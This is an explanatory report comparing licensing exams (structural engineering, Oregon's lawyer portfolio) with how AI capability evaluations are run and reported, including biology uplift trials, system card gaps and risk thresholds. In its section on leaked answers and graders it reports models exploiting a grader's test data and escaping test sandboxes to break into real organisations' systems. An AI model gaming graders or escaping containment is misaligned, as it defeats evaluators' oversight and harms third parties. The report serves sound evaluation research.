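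Josephson, who chairs a coalition that promotes structural engineering licences, reported being told that the testing company had no plans to rewrite its software or add monitors. NCEES told its 2025 annual meeting that opening one reference at a time reduces the delay in displaying large files, and that the test centres use the same equipment for all their clients. It did promise candidates an extra hour from April 2026.

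NCEES also said it had not expected pass rates to change much until a new panel of experts set a new passing standard, which it planned to do for the redesigned exam of April 2027. Until then, a statistical adjustment called equating would keep the standard the same even if one sitting's questions were harder than another's.

### What happened with an extra hour

*Structural Exam Changes*, Dekle's official notice to state boards, lists 60 more minutes as the only change to the depth sections for April 2026. The sections still had 60 questions of the same types, 40 of them scored. The current version of NCEES's *Structural* gives the results, published in July 2026.

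| First-time pass rate | Paper, year to September 2023 | Paper, October 2023 | Computer, April 2024 to June 2025 | Computer, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral, buildings | 31% of 529 | 39% of 271 | 18% of 447 | 63% of 131 |
| Vertical, buildings | 39% of 654 | 26% of 241 | 13% of 634 | 54% of 188 |
| Lateral, bridges | 27% of 71 | 29% of 34 | 48% of 119 | 63% of 32 |
| Vertical, bridges | 44% of 97 | 55% of 31 | 32% of 93 | 37% of 46 |
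| Lateral breadth | not separate | not separate | 45% of 510 | 45% of 167 |
| Vertical breadth | not separate | not separate | 46% of 742 | 44% of 209 |

(The computer rates for buildings and bridges are for the depth sections only.)

Repeaters did even better. In the buildings sections, 73% of 161 repeaters passed the lateral exam and 68% of 152 passed the vertical exam. Repeaters usually do worse than first-timers, as on the bar exam. But when more than 80% of candidates fail, most of the strong candidates fail too, and they can try again after more study and practice.

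The breadth sections are a useful comparison because they used the same test centres and the same kind of on-screen references, and their time limit did not change. Their first-time pass rates barely changed, so it is unlikely that candidates in general had become much better or that better software explains the rise. The comparison is imperfect because people can take the sections at different times, so the two groups overlap but are not the same.

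The timing of the rise also counts against the idea that candidates just needed to get used to the computer. First-time pass rates in the buildings sections were 16% and 14% in April 2024. They averaged 20% and 13% over the next two sittings, according to NCEES's *Squared* (2026), so a year of experience and shared advice had made little difference.

So the extra hour is a plausible cause. If candidates worked at an even pace, it gave them four hours for the scored questions, about as long as they had for the written problems on the paper exam. The results also returned to roughly their old level. Multiplying the breadth and depth rates as before gives an estimated first-time pass rate of between 24% and 44% for the whole vertical part for buildings, a range that includes the paper exam's rates of 26% and 39%.

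But bridge candidates got the same extra hour, and their pass rates rose by only 15 and 5 points, which could be chance in such small groups. They may have been less short of time to begin with. Bridge designers work largely from one national specification, while building designers use separate codes for loads, steel, concrete and other materials, so a limit of one open reference would slow building candidates more. Nobody has tested this explanation.

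The mix of candidates changed too. In the lateral buildings section, 155 repeaters took the exam over the two sittings from October 2024 to April 2025, while 161 took it in April 2026 alone. Some may have waited for the longer exam, since the boards had a year's notice and NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) announced a webinar on the coming changes. Waiting would also have given them more time to study. This can't be the main explanation for the improvement, because first-timers improved almost as much as repeaters did.

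A change in the pass mark is harder to rule out. NCEES had said the standard would stay the same until 2027, yet its 2026 guide says results for the depth sections need "standard-setting evaluations". The 2024 web page used the same wording, so the phrase may just describe the usual checks, but the panel may also have changed the pass mark.

The exam could become easier to pass even if the official standard stayed the same. Examiners usually equate two sittings by comparing how candidates do on questions that appear in both. If candidates answer the repeated questions better because they have more time, the calculation counts the improvement as greater ability, and more of them pass.

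### The comparisons that would separate the causes

NCEES changed the references, software, question types, length and scoring all at once, and the candidates changed too, so the fall in 2024 can't show whether personal books are better than supplied ones. Measuring the effect of the books would require randomly assigning candidates to use either their own books or the supplied references, with the same questions, time and pass mark. A second random assignment, to either one open window or several, would measure the effect of the software.

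The best way to test whether the time limit explains the rise in 2026 would be to randomly assign candidates five hours or six. NCEES could hardly do this in a real exam, where some people would fail because they got less time, but it could pay newly licensed engineers to take a practice exam, as the physicians' board did with volunteers.

NCEES may already have enough data for a simpler check, since its computers can record how long candidates spend on each question. If candidates had been short of time, the extra hour should have led to fewer blank or rushed answers near the end and more correct answers overall. If NCEES had instead lowered the pass mark, more candidates would have passed while getting about as many questions right as before. The results from October 2025, the last sitting with five hours, would also help, because the extra hour could not have caused a rise at that sitting.

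The format did not change again for October 2026, so those results, due around January, should show whether April's rates were a one-off. For April 2027, *Notice of Future Changes to NCEES Exams and Supporting Materials* (Dekle, 2026) announces new content, new design standards and a cut from 60 questions to 48. NCEES is removing only unscored questions, and candidates will have 7.5 minutes per question instead of six. The pass mark will also be new, so nobody will be able to attribute a rise or fall in 2027 to any one of these changes.

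Whatever the causes, the first-time pass rate for an exam that kept the same name went from 39% to 13% to 54% in about three years. A pass rate or an AI model's score means little unless whoever runs the test also reports the time allowed, the references available and how they could be used.

AI evaluators can find the cause much more easily than NCEES can, because they can change one condition at a time and run the same model afresh each time. A person who has taken the five-hour exam can't take the six-hour version as if for the first time.

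## A laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices in biology

An uplift trial estimates how much an AI model helps people complete a task. Researchers randomly assign some participants to work with the model and others to work without it, then compare the two groups' results. The comparison is necessary because a beginner who completes a difficult laboratory task with a model might also have managed with a search engine.

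An open-book exam, such as the physicians', instead measures what each person can achieve with the references available at work. If 60% of people succeed at a task with AI and 55% without it, an open-book exam would give the 60% figure, while an uplift trial would give the 5-point difference.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Earlier trials were short or had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks using low-risk materials. The three core tasks together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

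Everyone could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they could not email or message anyone for advice. One group of 77 could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI for the other 76, including the AI summaries in search results. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group.

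Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each and no teaching except on safety. They could repeat any task as often as they liked within those sessions. The rules barred them from studying the topics at home. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

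| Share who succeeded | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task. If AI made no difference, a gap in its favour as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider: 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and a gap that large would occur by chance 2.5% of the time. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. But the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, so there were up to four opportunities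 for a result like this to occur by chance.

More people in the AI group than in the group without AI also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people appear at every step of a task, and a few who start well can put their group ahead at many steps.

### What the trial rules out

The success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect.

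The difference in percentage points looks more reassuring. Its 95% interval, by Newcombe's method, runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without, a gain of 15 points. The trial rules out a gain that large under its conditions. But the same forecast implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial does not rule out. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed in both groups, but it is much less clear whether they overestimated the multiplier.

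With so few successes, the trial was too small to settle this. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. A 90% chance would require about 440 people in each group, by the usual approximation.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.) They put the chance of at least some benefit at about 86%. A modest benefit is probably the best guess, though this analysis is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

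Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that researchers who find no significant difference run an equivalence test. In this test, researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting such an effect.

Their example of an effect that would matter is a fivefold increase in performance. The interval for the core tasks excludes an increase that large, but a smaller one could matter too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold increase in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If doubling that risk is unacceptable, a sensible limit would be well below fivefold,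 and this trial could not show that AI's effect was below that limit.

### Better models and better users

The trial's results reflect the models of mid-2025, and those changed while it was running. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the study. Participants got GPT-5, for example, in the seventh of eight weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so studies like this will usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

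In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. They looked at one part of a core task that needed only a computer, choosing the right materials and method. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used a workable combination in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

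That changes the likely reason for the failures. If 12 of 56 people succeed after choosing correctly, the manual work looks like the main obstacle. If 12 of 29 do, the success rate at the manual stage is 41%, and bad advice from the models explains many of the other failures. The 29 may have been more careful people, though, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so a new trial could well find a larger effect.

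In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so the 2025 trial is not good evidence that current models are safe.

The novices may also have used AI badly. About 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do manual work teaches more than reading about it. Heavier users of AI were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit from practice.

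Other conditions of the trial could have raised or lowered the result. An attacker might work for a year instead of 156 hours, and might care far more about success than someone paid by the hour. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to set one up and obtain the materials. Righetti says we don't yet know whether trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world. Such trials also measure the average recruit, while much of the danger may come from a few unusually capable people.

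More skilled participants might gain more from AI, since they can spot bad advice and ask better questions, or less, because they need less help. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts, but expects these to be much harder to run, since experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

### Testing a model without a person

Most biology tests put questions directly to a model. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 had by early 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. o3 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial. A benchmark question, like an exam question, already contains the relevant facts, but a novice may not know which facts to give the model and may not recognise a wrong answer.

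Newer tests include more of the messiness of real work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. A good score shows that the model can interpret such data, but not that a novice could produce it or carry out the model's advice.

AI can help novices a great deal with tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. Only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so the result may not hold for novices in general.

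Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using them and 33% for experts. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone as well as people with and without it, so that researchers can see how much of the model's ability people use. Without the model-only result, an evaluator might attribute a low score to the model when the user was the problem. Better user training or a better interface could then raise the risk without any change in the model.

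### Should the comparison group have the internet?

Attackers already have the internet, so denying it to the comparison group would give AI credit for facts that anyone could look up. The study by Zhang and colleagues has an example of how much this can matter. On one virology task, they gave both groups the published paper that described the key method. Those without AI averaged 58%, and those with it 53%. (Participants' instructions for this task were incomplete and the models sometimes refused to help, so the paper may not be the only reason that AI showed no benefit.)

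An internet without AI hardly exists any more, which makes the comparison difficult. If researchers block AI, the comparison group has to use a version of the internet that few people now use. If they don't, that group gets some of the same help and the measured effect shrinks. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies. One expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where people who aren't given the drug usually can't get it elsewhere. In the laboratory trial, researchers supplied and monitored the computers, but four people in the internet group still admitted occasionally using AI. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

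Giving the comparison group last year's AI creates another problem, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog". Suppose each new generation of models makes novices 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the last. Every trial would show the same modest increase, but after five generations novices would be 7.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start.

Even so, a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it adds to the models people already have. If an attacker can download a model that is nearly as good, holding back the new one protects few people. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs to know how far AI as a whole has raised the danger, so it needs a fixed baseline. The 2025 internet group could be that baseline if later trials use the same tasks and similar participants.

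The best design therefore has three groups: one with the internet but no AI, one with the internet and existing AI, and one with the new model. Righetti says that adding a model is straightforward once a trial has its participants. But splitting the same participants into three groups would make each estimate less precise, and the 2025 trial was already too small with two groups.

The difference between groups also doesn't show how large the danger is. If 40% of novices could do something catastrophic with the internet alone and 42% could with AI, AI would add little, but the situation would still be an emergency. Researchers therefore need to report each group's success rate as well as the difference. The tools they allow should depend on the claim they want to make.

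| Claim | Tools to allow | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task itself | Search, software and a large token budget | The model's success rate |
| AI makes novices more capable | Internet for everyone, AI for one group | Difference between groups |
| A new model adds to the danger | Internet and existing AI for everyone, the new model for one group | Difference between groups |
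| Novices can now do a dangerous task | Everything an attacker could get, including advice from people | Novices' success rate |
| Safeguards prevent misuse | The same model with safeguards on for one group and off for another | Difference between groups |

An open-book exam is most like a test of what novices can now do, because both should allow whatever people have in real life. But some exam rules would make a risk estimate too low if a safety test copied them. For example, the physicians' board bans help from other people because it has to judge the doctor. An attacker can ask a friend, and someone who follows a model's instructions without understanding them may be just as dangerous as someone who understands them. On many of the computer tasks, novices would have scored higher by handing in the model's answer unchanged.

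## What AI developers report about attempts, scaffolds and tools

When a company releases a leading AI model, it usually publishes a system card describing how it tested the model and how dangerous it thinks the model is. Anthropic's cards are among the longest, with more than 200 pages for Claude Mythos 5.1. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model stingy by comparison. Mowshowitz was more critical of Google, complaining in *Claude Opus 4.5* that its report on Gemini 3 Pro named tests without giving the results.

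Published results often come without the number of attempts or the token budget, as the table below shows for five recent tests. The cyber figures come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article comparing the leading models. The Mythos 5.2 figures come from passages of Anthropic's card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.) "Not given" means the detail does not appear alongside the result.

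| Test and model | Attempts and score | Limit per attempt | Scaffold, tools and web access | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (cyber), GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% on first attempt, 99.2% within four | Not given | Not given | Apparently off |
| ExploitGym (cyber), Fable 5.1 | 30.4%, attempts not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 and 0.87, attempts not given | Not given | Model works in many steps, tools not given | Safety training removed for several scores |
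| Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 | 0.58, average of all trials | Not given | Not given | Safety training removed for several scores |
| Planning exercise, Mythos 5.2 | No plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | 16 hours | People used the model with its tools | Not given |

Anthropic says it described its virology tests in detail in earlier cards. Readers may find the missing settings there, but would have to assume that Anthropic has not changed them since.

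SRE-Bench shows why it helps to report success within several attempts as well as on the first. In this test, a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had the same chance of success, four attempts would have solved 96%. Retries solved less than a third of the tasks that Sol failed at first, which suggests that it couldn't solve most of the others. GPT-6 Astra's retries solved about 93% of the tasks it failed at first, so those failures were mostly bad luck.

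Small changes to a test's software can also change which model scores higher. Anthropic recently updated the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks multiple-choice questions about laboratory images, to support newer models' settings. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and all four scores are far above the human experts' average of 0.221.

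### Testing a model without its safety training

Anthropic ran some of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, an earlier stage of the model without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

This version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects it may be more prone to overconfident plans than the released model. It also comes from an earlier point in training, so it may lack skills the final model gained later. Anthropic calls it representative. For the automated tests for novel weapons, Anthropic used the final model, where refusals were apparently less of a problem.

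The card is not entirely clear about which scores came from which version. Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final model, but two pages later it writes that several scores come from the earlier one. An evaluator worried about missing a capability could run both versions on every test and report the higher score.

### How scores become decisions

Licensing boards publish a pass mark, and a computer can apply it. The thresholds for AI models mostly describe what a model could help someone do, so a person has to judge whether the test results fit the description.

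The description may also determine which tools a test must allow. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A test that withheld those tools could not show that a model was below the Critical threshold. OpenAI responded by strengthening its protections and planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a group of testers at first.

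Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert threshold below each critical level of capability, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous enough to need the strongest safeguards.

### Anthropic's biology judgements on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team developing a new weapon could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.

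For CB-1, Anthropic set a benchmark of 0.80 on its two long virology tasks, which ask a model to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The margin of 0.01 could easily be luck, but Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 either way and applies the matching safeguards. Anthropic also plans to retire its test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past suppliers' screening, because the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not.

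No automated score can establish that a model could replace a world-leading specialist, so the CB-2 judgement relies on people. In tests of Mythos 5.1, experts used the model to develop attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic stresses that no expert has yet given a model the top rating. The highest rating matters here because an average could hide one expert who found a way to get exceptional help.

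A second exercise tested whether the model could replace expertise. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. With only two specialist teams and three generalist ones, the exercise could easily have missed a real advantage for specialists. The specialists also spotted a technical trade-off that the model had missed.

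Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only experts would catch. It also tended to produce the same design however people prompted it, which limits what an attacker could gain from repeated attempts.

Claude Opus 5.5 came three weeks later. Anthropic judged that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2. It therefore treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, as it had with Mythos 5.1. Relying on this comparison is reasonable when the change between models is small, but it makes the new judgement depend on the previous one. Anthropic had described its June decision that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 as much less clear than its decisions about earlier models.

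The next increase was larger. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the new models on 9 November, seven weeks after Opus 5.5. In the planning exercises for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. By that estimate, assuming eight-hour days, teams using the model did in 16 hours what would have taken 120 hours without it, up from 67 for Opus 5.5.

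Of the 32 participants in two exercises, 27 said that they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. These are opinions, and the published passages mention no comparison group that worked without it. Predictions of how much AI will help can be badly wrong, as they were in the laboratory trial of novices.

Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often cited research that was barely relevant or overestimated how new an idea was. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold" and doubts that this method will catch a sudden jump in advance.

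That criticism seems right. Expert judgement is unavoidable for a threshold like CB-2, but Anthropic could say beforehand what would change its mind. For example, it might treat the threshold as reached if two experts gave the model the top rating, or if a generalist team scored 7 out of 10 for feasibility. Without such a commitment, it is hard to tell whether the company applies the same standard to each new model. The standard can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons.

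Anthropic does leave some margin for error in practice. It gave Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 extra biology safeguards even though it judged all three to be below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers should make this practice explicit. Developers would keep the top thresholds and add warning levels below them, based on how far a model has removed particular obstacles to making a weapon. This would answer part of Mowshowitz's objection, because the evaluator would have to name the obstacles and say what counts as removing one.

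### Which failures an evaluator can fix

Better tools and more time might have raised Mythos 5.2's low feasibility scores. Teams reported serious problems with the products and tools they used, which Anthropic says were not necessarily the model's fault. They also had only 16 hours, whereas CB-2 concerns a well-funded team that could work for months. The model's poor judgement about which research matters is stronger evidence than these scores that it falls short of CB-2.

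METR drew a similar distinction in its 2024 elicitation guidance. It asked evaluators to read failed runs and work out why the model had failed. If the model had refused, given up early, used the wrong format for a command or hit a fault in a tool, an attacker or a later developer could probably fix the failure with modest extra training or a better scaffold. If the model lacked the knowledge or reasoning the task required, the failure was more likely to be real.

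Suppose a model solves 18 of 50 tasks, or 36%, and the threshold is 50%. The evaluator reads the 32 failed runs and finds that nine ended in refusals or tool faults. Without those problems, the model might have solved all nine and scored 54%. The evaluator should fix the problems and rerun the nine tasks, since the model might still fail some. If there is no time for that, it is safer to assume the model would score 54%.

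Evaluators can only test the tools and prompts available at the time, but a safety decision has to hold until the next evaluation. In the meantime, users will find better prompts and developers will build better scaffolds. METR's guidance therefore added a safety margin for later improvements. A model at 45% in this example might count as over the threshold if evaluators expected those improvements to add ten points. The margin is hard to set because nobody knows how much better the next scaffold will be.

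No single set of rules has replaced the guidance. AISI now checks whether a model's capability curve has flattened, while Anthropic has moved away from simple thresholds. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on an Anthropic card, says that the version of its safety policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on judging the overall risk. This lets the company consider evidence that doesn't fit a single score, but makes the margin harder for outsiders to see or challenge.

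METR's work for Anthropic has changed too. In its test of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined two specific questions: whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

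Anthropic described the findings of METR's outside testing as consistent with its own judgement about AI research. But METR says it did not intend to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text. The findings support Anthropic's judgement but are not an independent ruling on the threshold.

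### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods. Its code of practice for these models, published in 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance. Signatories agree to reduce the risk of underestimating a model and the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Their elicitation methods should at least match what the relevant misusers could manage, and the scaffolds and tools should match those of expected use.

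The code doesn't set a number of attempts or tokens, but evaluators would struggle to justify a single short attempt if the misuser they had in mind could make fifty long ones. Signatories must describe their evaluations in a report to the EU's AI Office, though the public may see only a summary.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. But the law doesn't require a set level of effort to draw out a model's capabilities, or a list of the attempts and tools for each test. A developer could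 probably comply with a card that has all the gaps in the table above.

### Leaked answers and exploited graders

A model with web access may find the answers to a test instead of working them out. This resembles the leaked questions that led USMLE to cancel exam scores, except that the model can look for the answers during the test. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that models answer with a search tool. Such a list can block known copies of the questions, but people can post new copies that it doesn't cover.

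Blocking web access doesn't remove answers that were in a model's training data. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. On a version labelled June to August 2026, it scored 39%. If the newer version uses flaws disclosed in those months, as the label suggests, the answers are less likely to have been in Astra's training data. But the newer flaws may just be harder, so the gap doesn't prove that Astra had memorized answers to the old ones. An evaluator could check by comparing scores on old and new flaws that experts consider equally difficult.

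A model can also exploit the grader. In one case from the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, the model found the test data the grader would use and trained on it. This is like studying the exam paper in advance, and a high score would be little evidence of how well the result would work on new data. Anthropic excluded such trials from the final scores.

Excluding attempts in which the model cheated is sensible but can still bias the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and succeeds honestly in three, fails in four and cheats in three.

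| How the evaluator treats the three cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As successes | 60% |
| Excludes them | 43% |
| As failures | 30% |

Leaving them out assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded in those runs as often as in the rest. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 30% is closer to what it can do without cheating. The best solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. Otherwise, the evaluator should report how many runs involved cheating so that readers can work out all three figures.

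In a cyber test, a model's cheating may matter more than its score. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests involving outside partners' environments and broken into the real systems of three organisations.

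A licensing board usually learns little about a candidate's medical knowledge from cheating, but a model that breaks out of its test has shown real hacking skill, even if its score on the assigned task is worthless. Deleting the run would discard some of the best evidence of danger. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because these incidents had made it less certain of its assessment.

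Tool access is therefore a security decision as well as a scientific one. A test environment should give the model everything the relevant attacker would have, but no way to reach the grader's files or other people's computers. Where a test needs the web, a saved copy of selected pages is safer than a live connection, though it makes some attacks harder to simulate. OpenAI says it will recommend security controls to outside groups that run its riskier tests. This is overdue, since the Anthropic incidents involved environments that other organisations provided.

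### Full effort or realistic conditions

Most people who work on dangerous-capability evaluations want testers to push a model as hard as they can, with its safeguards turned off and with good tools and a large budget, because safeguards can fail, someone can steal the model, and a better scaffold may appear soon after release. If a model can't do a dangerous task even under the most favourable conditions, there is no need to test how well its safeguards work for that task.

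The argument for testing under realistic conditions is that a high score under ideal ones doesn't measure how much harm is likely. OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without its public safeguards, so they apply to a model that ordinary customers cannot get. And elicitation has no natural end. A critic can always say that the model would have succeeded with one more prompt or tool, in which case no failure would ever count as evidence of safety. Overestimating danger also has drawbacks. Anthropic admits that the wide safety margin on Fable 5.1 blocks some harmless cyber work.

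The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose an unprotected model succeeds at a harmful task in 60% of attempts, and safeguards stop 98% of attempts, so that each attempt has a 1.2% chance of success. An attacker who can make fifty independent attempts has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the attacker's account the first time a safeguard is triggered, that chance drops to about 1.2%, unless the attacker can open new accounts.

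Evaluators would therefore be wrong to estimate harm to the public from the 60% figure, or to call the model incapable because of the 1.2% figure. The EU code calls for elements of both kinds of test, since evaluators must match the skills of misusers as well as the tools of expected use. It makes sense to measure what the unprotected model can do first, and use that result to decide which safeguards it needs. The evaluator should then test the protected model against people trying to get round its safeguards, with a realistic number of accounts and attempts. Anthropic does roughly this by testing Mythos for its underlying capabilities and Fable for what ordinary users can get, and it states in its card which model each test used.

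## Oregon's supervised-practice portfolio for new lawyers

Law graduates in Oregon can qualify without the bar exam by working under an experienced lawyer and submitting some of their work for grading. *New Pathways to Practice* (Pampena, 2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court approved this route, the Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination, in November 2023, and that it opened to people graduating in May 2024. Candidates receive a provisional licence, so they advise real clients while examiners are still assessing their work.

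The route was originally going to be called the Supervised Practice Pathway. The Oregon State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, explains in notes on the draft rules that the drafting committee changed the name because it thought the graded portfolio mattered at least as much as the hours of practice.

### Hours, documents and supervisors

Candidates must complete 675 hours of work. Rotter, in *Embracing a new pathway to attorney licensure*, equates this with the time most people spend studying for the bar exam. That makes the two routes similar in effort, but it isn't evidence that 675 hours of practice is enough.

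The Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Handbook for Provisional Licensees* (2026) also requires eight pieces of legal writing, two client interviews or counselling sessions, two negotiations and evidence of competence in professional ethics. The writing can be anything lawyers normally produce, such as a court motion, a contract or a letter of advice. Each piece must address at least one legal issue that the others do not, and three must be at least 1,500 words long.

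*The Oregon Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination*, the Oregon State Bar's original rules, requires supervisors to have been active members of the Oregon bar for at least two years, and of some bar for three of the last five. They must work for the same employer as the candidate and can't be the candidate's close family. A public disciplinary record disqualifies them unless the examiners grant a waiver.

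The supervisor, or a colleague they choose, watches the candidate's interviews and negotiations and rates them on a form with set criteria. The state's Board of Bar Examiners and the graders it appoints then decide whether each piece of the portfolio shows minimum competence. Graders read the written work directly, but for interviews and negotiations they see only the ratings and the candidate's own account, because the conversations are confidential.

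### From first draft to grade

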